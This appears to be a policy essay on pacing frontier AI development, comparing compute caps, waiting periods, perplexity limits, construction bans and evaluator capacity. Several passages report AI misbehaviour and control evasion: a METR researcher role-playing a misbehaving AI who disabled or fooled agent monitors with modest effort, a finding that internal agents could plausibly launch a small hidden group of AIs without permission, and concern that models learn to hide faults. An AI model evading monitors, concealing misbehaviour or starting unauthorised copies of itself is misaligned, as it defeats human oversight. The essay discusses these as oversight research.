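People who favour a slower pace have specific plans for the extra time. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, would use it to improve methods for understanding what happens inside models, give outside auditors more practice, investigate individual incidents in depth and prepare for biological attacks. Nearly all of this work can start with today's models.

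Whether the delay would help depends largely on how much today's failures resemble future ones. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because that suggested OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. Spending a year removing visible faults could therefore make models safer, or it could only make their faults harder to see.

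Some critics object to any slowdown because they expect AI to be less powerful than Amodei does, or because they think its benefits are too valuable to postpone. Amodei accepts that delay does harm, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more concerned with who would control the pace. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and notes that the company was not worried enough to postpone its stock market listing. These are good reasons not to let Anthropic decide how the industry uses extra time, but they don't show that the time would be useless.

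### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could make better use of the time before a model is finished. They study how a company trains its models, check that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. None of this requires a finished model, so a longer gap between models gives them more time to look for problems.

METR has already tried this kind of work. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and managed to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's agents "with modest effort". But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost at once. The experiment required more access than sending prompts to a finished model.

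The same report favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals over testing each model when it comes out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small group of AIs running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. The assessment began in mid-February and METR published the report in May, so the work took about three months.

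Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Bank supervisors, the precedent Amodei cites, have government authority. Karpf compares evaluators without that authority to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron. The evaluators would also earn much less than the company's engineers, so many would end up applying for jobs there.

OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change any of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Embedded evaluators can still find problems that a company wants to fix, but they are much less useful when it doesn't want to fix them, unless they can publish freely or report to someone with the power to act.

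### When assessments fall behind

Slower compute growth can also help by spacing models further apart. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, also quoted by thezvi, argues that researchers used to have time between releases to examine each model, and that faster progress is shrinking that time. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra came out ten weeks apart. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and each needed its own assessment.

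In an invented example, five developers each finish a new frontier model every three months, or 20 models a year in total. A full assessment takes one team three months, and four teams work in parallel. A backlog forms when:

models per year > 12 × number of teams / months per assessment

The four teams can assess 16 models a year (12 × 4 / 3), so the backlog grows by four a year. After two years, eight models are waiting and a new one has to wait six months for a free team. Its assessment takes another three months, by which time its developer has finished three newer models.

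The next table shows what happens to the eight waiting models if compute growth then slows. It assumes, as before, that halving the growth of compute halves the pace of progress, and also that developers wait for the same amount of progress before each new model. The last row assumes instead that AI researchers keep improving methods at today's pace whatever happens to compute.

| Growth in compute per year | Time between one developer's models | Models per year | The backlog of eight |
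|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3 months | 20 | Grows by four a year |
| 3-fold | 3.8 months | 15.8 | Hardly changes |
| 2.5-fold | 4.5 months | 13.2 | Clears in about three years |
| 2-fold | 6 months | 10 | Clears in 16 months |
| 2-fold, but AI research keeps its pace | 3.5 months | 17.3 | Grows by 1.3 a year |

A moderate slowdown would therefore not clear the backlog quickly. With no slowdown, adding a fifth team would stop the backlog growing, and adding three teams would clear it in a year, sooner than halving compute growth would. But skilled people are hard to find, and the developers also want to hire them.

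In practice, models don't arrive evenly. If all five developers finish in the same month, one model has to wait three months, even if the assessment teams have nothing to do later in the year. Developers may also respond to slower progress by releasing smaller improvements just as often, in which case the slowdown would not reduce the backlog. Because developers aren't obliged to wait for a full assessment, a backlog today would consist mostly of models already in use. Assessors would probably skip the older ones, so about one model in five would never get a full assessment.

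### Safety work needs chips too

Testing a finished model takes little compute. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If each task took 100 requests of the usual length for a coding agent, a model would write 5.4 billion tokens. One server rack running a model the size of Kimi K2.6 could write that many in half a day. A model that needed four times as many chips would take two days on the same rack.

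Monitoring takes much more compute because the amount grows with use. OpenAI now checks all of Astra's work with tools for signs of misbehaviour, at what it calls a "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. If the monitor used a tenth as much compute as the model, it would take up 91 racks in a fleet of 1,000. Turning it off would let the company serve 10% more customers, a strong temptation when chips are short.

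Safety research also needs compute. Some experiments are cheap, like Anthropic's $18,000 project on supervising stronger models, but experiments on full-scale models need far more chips.

No frontier developer is known to publish the share of its compute that goes to safety. The figure would be hard to interpret, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. One proposal discussed by thezvi would set a minimum share, but that would also require deciding what counts as safety work. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a compute shortage reduces safety work more than other research.

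Even if safety research keeps a constant share of a company's compute, the shortage slows it along with the company's other research. If R&D compute doubles in a year instead of quadrupling, safety researchers end the year with half the compute they would otherwise have had. The delay therefore gives little benefit to experiments that need many chips, and more to work that depends mainly on people's time, such as writing rules or grading uplift trials.

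Outside testers also depend partly on the developers' chips. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic promised "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. That should help, but a tester who relies on the company's goodwill for compute has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

There is better evidence that developers have rushed tests than that scarce chips were the reason. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4 in 2023. By 2025 it was giving some testers only days for work that had once taken weeks or months, according to a Financial Times report cited in EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*. The same page reports less than a week of testing for o3. METR had three weeks with that model, so the time probably varied between testers.

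Competition between developers could explain these short tests even without a shortage, but a shortage can add to the pressure to keep them short. If a new model needs half as many chips per answer as the old one, a developer could serve twice as many customers with the same chips by switching to it, and each week of testing delays that gain.

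## Deciding whether to rely on physical limits or set limits by law

A shortage of chips or power slows developers without giving them any reason to test more. A government that wants time for risk assessment can leave the pace to such shortages, stop the construction of data centres, control how developers divide their compute, or limit how fast the models themselves advance. Pacing AI development has many supporters, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what it would involve, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

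The table has two rows for limits on the models themselves, because a waiting period and a capability limit work differently.

| Choice | What it slows | When it acts | Who can evade it | Does the time go to assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Growth of total compute | Now, but unevenly | Anyone who can pay for a way round | Only if developers choose |
| Ban on construction | New and upgraded American sites | When the law passes, with a later effect on models | Builders abroad, unless an export ban stops them | Only indirectly |
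| Rules on the use of compute | Research that makes models more capable | Once auditors can check the accounts | Companies that hide or mislabel work, and foreign developers | A share of compute goes to safety research |
| Waiting period | Use of the newest model in research | With the next advanced model | Companies that advance in small steps, and foreign developers | Yes, if the law requires tests during the wait |
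| Capability limit | Models beyond a set score | When a model nears the limit | Developers who distort the score or improve models in ways it misses | Yes, if only a safety milestone lifts it |

### When a shortage stores up progress

Whether a shortage creates an overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods, depends on what is short and how buyers respond.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of working compute and has ordered enough chips to double that in a year, but its new site gets no electricity for the whole year. If it accepts the chips anyway, it ends the year with 100 units in storage. Once the power arrives, its compute doubles within weeks and returns to its old trend, so assessors face a year's growth all at once after a year with none. If the developer postpones its order instead, no chips accumulate in storage, and its compute takes another year to reach 200 units after the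 power arrives. Its later growth also comes a year late, so assessors get a longer delay and no sudden jump.

If a power shortage had stretched installation from three months to six, about 4 million more of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would have been waiting to be installed. If the shortage had then ended suddenly, working computing capacity would have risen by a third, or about three months' growth at that year's rate. Such a jump is unlikely worldwide because sites get their power at different times, but a developer with one very large site could experience it.

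A chip shortage leaves no chips in storage, and supply recovers only as fast as factories can expand. Developers use most new methods immediately on the chips they have, but an overhang can still build up from methods that help only in training runs too large for those chips. Suppose methods improve threefold while a developer waits to start its next large run, and the compute for that run then doubles. The new model would have six times the effective compute of the last one. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, its time horizon would be about 2.3 times as long, a gain equal to roughly four months of progress at the present pace. If the wait lasted a year, the developer would still be well behind its old trend.

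Legal limits create overhangs too. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a cap on training leaves developers with unused methods, which rivals could steal. A cap on research compute leaves chips running, and a company could switch them back to research immediately. The paper argues that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. A government can also lift a legal limit in steps, while the end of a shortage is unplanned.

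A deliberate delay can also have conditions. When Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run, it moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It promised to extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't tell how serious the issues were. A developer waiting for power or chips has no comparable reason to stop and check its work, and it can often end the wait early by paying for on-site generation or renting someone else's chips.

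### Stopping construction

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States, including projects already under way, until Congress passed a set of other laws.

The definition covers any site whose operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also covers a site used for anything else if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to one rack or uses liquid cooling. Frontier sites, with racks that draw over 100 kilowatts, would easily qualify, and so would many others. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objects that ordinary cloud and company data centres can have the same features, and that AI made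 up only about a quarter of data-centre work in 2025.

To lift the ban, Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth from AI with the public. The laws would also have to let local communities reject new data centres, and ensure that the centres created union jobs and did not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. Even then, the ban would continue until one of these laws expressly ended it.

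The bill would require risk assessment only for approving products before release, so a company could still use an unapproved model internally. A developer whose models passed every test would still have to wait while Congress settled questions about jobs and subsidies. The bill would also require quarterly reports on each site's water, noise, wages and energy, among other things, but not on its chips or models.

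Existing sites could go on training. The bill bars upgrades, and its definition of a data centre includes server racks, which suggests that operators could not install newer chips, though this is not explicit. If operators could install them, compute at a site with a fixed power supply might grow 34% a year, the rate at which OpenAI's compute per watt has risen, and double in a little over two years. If they couldn't, a developer could still move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI used about half of its compute for customers and half for R&D in 2025, so moving half of the customers' share to R&D would increase its R&D compute by 50%.

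Data centre construction could also move abroad. Purser cites Singapore, which paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 while large cloud companies committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. To counter this, the bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres or large-scale AI work in any country without comparable laws. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), says this would stop a global race to build dangerous AI.

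Singapore had no such control over the world's chips, so its experience is weak evidence about a ban that includes that control. Purser's other, more serious objection is that a country would have to match American conditions on jobs, subsidies and the environment as well as on safety before it could buy chips. Purser thinks the United States should save its influence over chip supply for agreements about AI safety, because long-lasting controls encourage other countries to make their own chips.

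If the export clause worked, chipmakers would have few places to send chips, so they would have to cut production or build up stock. When the ban ended, much of that stock would sit unused for 12 to 18 months while new buildings went up. This would make the jump in computing power more gradual, except at sites that builders had left nearly finished.

The bill has little chance of passing. Daly (2026) reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists the House version, introduced on 24 June, as pending in committee. In Maine, both chambers of the legislature voted to halt new data center projects of 20 megawatts or more until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the moratorium in April, according to Built In's *These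 States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*.

### Directing how companies use their compute

A construction ban limits total compute but lets companies decide how to divide it. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, would instead regulate how companies divide their compute and let the total grow. It proposed this in response to "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter in which over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

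AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that each frontier company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, but the company could still earn money from its existing models. In an emergency, the government could raise the customers' share to 100%, which would stop frontier training.

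The proposal would require companies to publish the code and results from their safety share, with limited exceptions. This would avoid the need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used the share to improve its models would be spending its own resources on improvements its competitors could copy. However, a company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

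A company could also cheat through its customers. It might train on their conversations, or have another firm use its model to generate training data, and count either as customer service. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. Auditors with employee-level access would check the accounts, and whistleblowers would have legal protection.

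*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that a company record every job on its chips, classify each by whether it makes models more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In the paper's example, 64% of the compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to customers. A government, or the company itself, could then cap the capabilities share at 15%. New racks not yet in use would be reported as idle compute, so the reports could also reveal an overhang as it built up.

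Dean and Larsen (2026), in a longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies report every two weeks and think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI research rapidly accelerates itself, by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure:

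years to regain the old research compute = log(old share / new share) / log(yearly growth in total compute)

Cutting research's share of a company's compute from 64% to 15% reduces its research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, research compute returns to its old level after about one year and then grows as fast as before. A fixed percentage cap therefore delays growth once but doesn't permanently slow it. If total compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the recovery would take 19 months, so the same cap would be more effective during a chip shortage.

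The AI Futures Project accepts that a fixed percentage limit gains most of its time early, when models are less dangerous and extra time is worth less. In the summer, its ideal was a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might require that danger to stay below a threshold such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. This would tie the pace of AI development directly to risk assessment, but nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, now prefers compute caps to rules that depend on judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

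### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Of the options, this wait most directly affects internal deployment, which power and chip shortages hardly delay.

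A company could sell the model during the wait if the model passed the required tests, so the public might get it before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one. The AI Futures Project, which suggested a wait of about nine months, considers this an advantage because society would have time to respond to new abilities before they sped up research.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days "as an experiment". Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, and until it ends, Anthropic cannot use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times confirms the figure and adds that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

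A wait of 60 to 90 days includes about 43 to 64 working days, two to three times the 20 that the European code considers appropriate for most serious risks. A 14-day wait includes only ten working days and is shorter than the 18 days that Anthropic and the government needed to review, repair and retest Fable 5. Two weeks could therefore be long enough to find a serious fault but would often be too short to fix it.

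A waiting period would have a modest effect on AI progress. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They use the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of results don't independently confirm each other.

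The total delay can exceed the wait because each new generation has to wait. It doesn't exceed it by much, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland also assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a company might avoid the wait by advancing in steps too small to count as "significantly greater".

Enforcing the wait also requires the same accounts of a company's compute as a compute cap does. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could obey the rule on the chips its auditors watch and break it on others.

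California's SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, would combine a waiting period with a cap on the share of compute used for frontier research, both starting in April 2027. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, the bill would apply to developers that had spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The waiting period would run from the last change to the model's weights, so a developer could not begin it early and then keep improving the model. Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors, so their support for it is not independent.

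### Limiting capability by perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 0.69 in this example; a lower loss is better. In the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7.

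Developers would promise not to pass the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. This ties the time to safety work more firmly than a fixed wait would, because the limit would stay in place if developers missed the milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. For now, these are proposals for an industry standard and have no legal force.

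A fair comparison between companies would have to account for how their models divide text into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, if two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Measuring the loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference.

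In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes shared measures but points out that perplexity measures a model after pre-training, so it misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, reports Kaplan's figures in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

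Kaplan also argues that companies could worsen the number on purpose at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, even if the model is extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but would probably miss some subtler ones.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misbehaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

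Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* finds that open models with the same perplexity have improved about 52% as fast as the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Slowing the growth of time horizons by that much from today would delay one-month tasks by about nine months, though Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly to companies actively working around a limit.

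Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as one part of a larger set of limits. That seems right, because a limit on perplexity alone would mostly change how companies improve their models.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has been accused of this because it supports regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside the company. Karpf makes a version of the capture accusation, complaining that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic.

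Which companies a rule burdens depends more on its details than on who proposed it. A percentage cap is easiest for a company with many customers, since a developer with few would have to rent out most of its chips or leave them idle. The waiting period mainly affects the leading companies, because a company that is catching up has fewer models advanced enough to trigger it. A spending threshold like the one in SB 27 exempts small companies.

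Amodei also takes positions that would expose Anthropic to stricter rules. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that states should remain free in most areas to go further than a federal law, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from being sued for harm. These positions don't rule out regulatory capture, but they make the simplest version of the charge less convincing.

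Regulatory capture is a bigger danger when officials have to judge which risks are acceptable, because companies can lobby them and a government can punish a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project considers compute caps less vulnerable to this, because they apply equally to every frontier company and a breach is easier to prove.

### Competition with China

Daly reports that Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed with the Trump administration's interior secretary that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China. This objection applies to some degree to every American limit, so it matters how long a delay each one would cause.

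The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. It thinks China would still need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. If that is right, the few months of delay caused by a 60 to 90 day wait would probably fit within the lead. A 15% cap might use up much of the lead, and a construction ban has no end date.

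*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which will matter more as AI does more of the research. This makes a cap on use look better than a ban on construction, which would let the advantage shrink. Under a cap, American companies would keep adding chips. The resulting overhang would make the cap risky to lift, but it would also be a reserve that companies could return to research if China came close.

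A slower pace would also give American companies more time to protect their models from theft. But these replies justify only a limited delay. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore need an agreement with China. Such an agreement would create its own overhang, and the AI Futures Project warns that chips kept from research for years would be "dry tinder" if the agreement collapsed.

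### What to put in place first

A government could start with verified accounts of how companies use their compute, because it can't properly enforce a cap or a waiting period without them. Companies could publish these accounts before anyone agreed on how much to slow down, and the accounts would show whether a chip shortage was reducing the compute available for customers, safety work or research.

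A waiting period is the best next step if the aim is to gain time for assessment. It should be long enough for a normal outside test and continue until the developer has fixed any serious fault the test finds. A cap on research compute would provide more time, but it would give up more of the lead over China and require safety researchers who are ready to use the extra chips. A construction ban is a poor way to gain time for assessment, whatever its merits for people who live near data centres.

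The law would also have to take effect early enough. At the present pace, public models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks about five months after SB 27 took effect. A federal law that took effect in 2028 would come too late to delay that.
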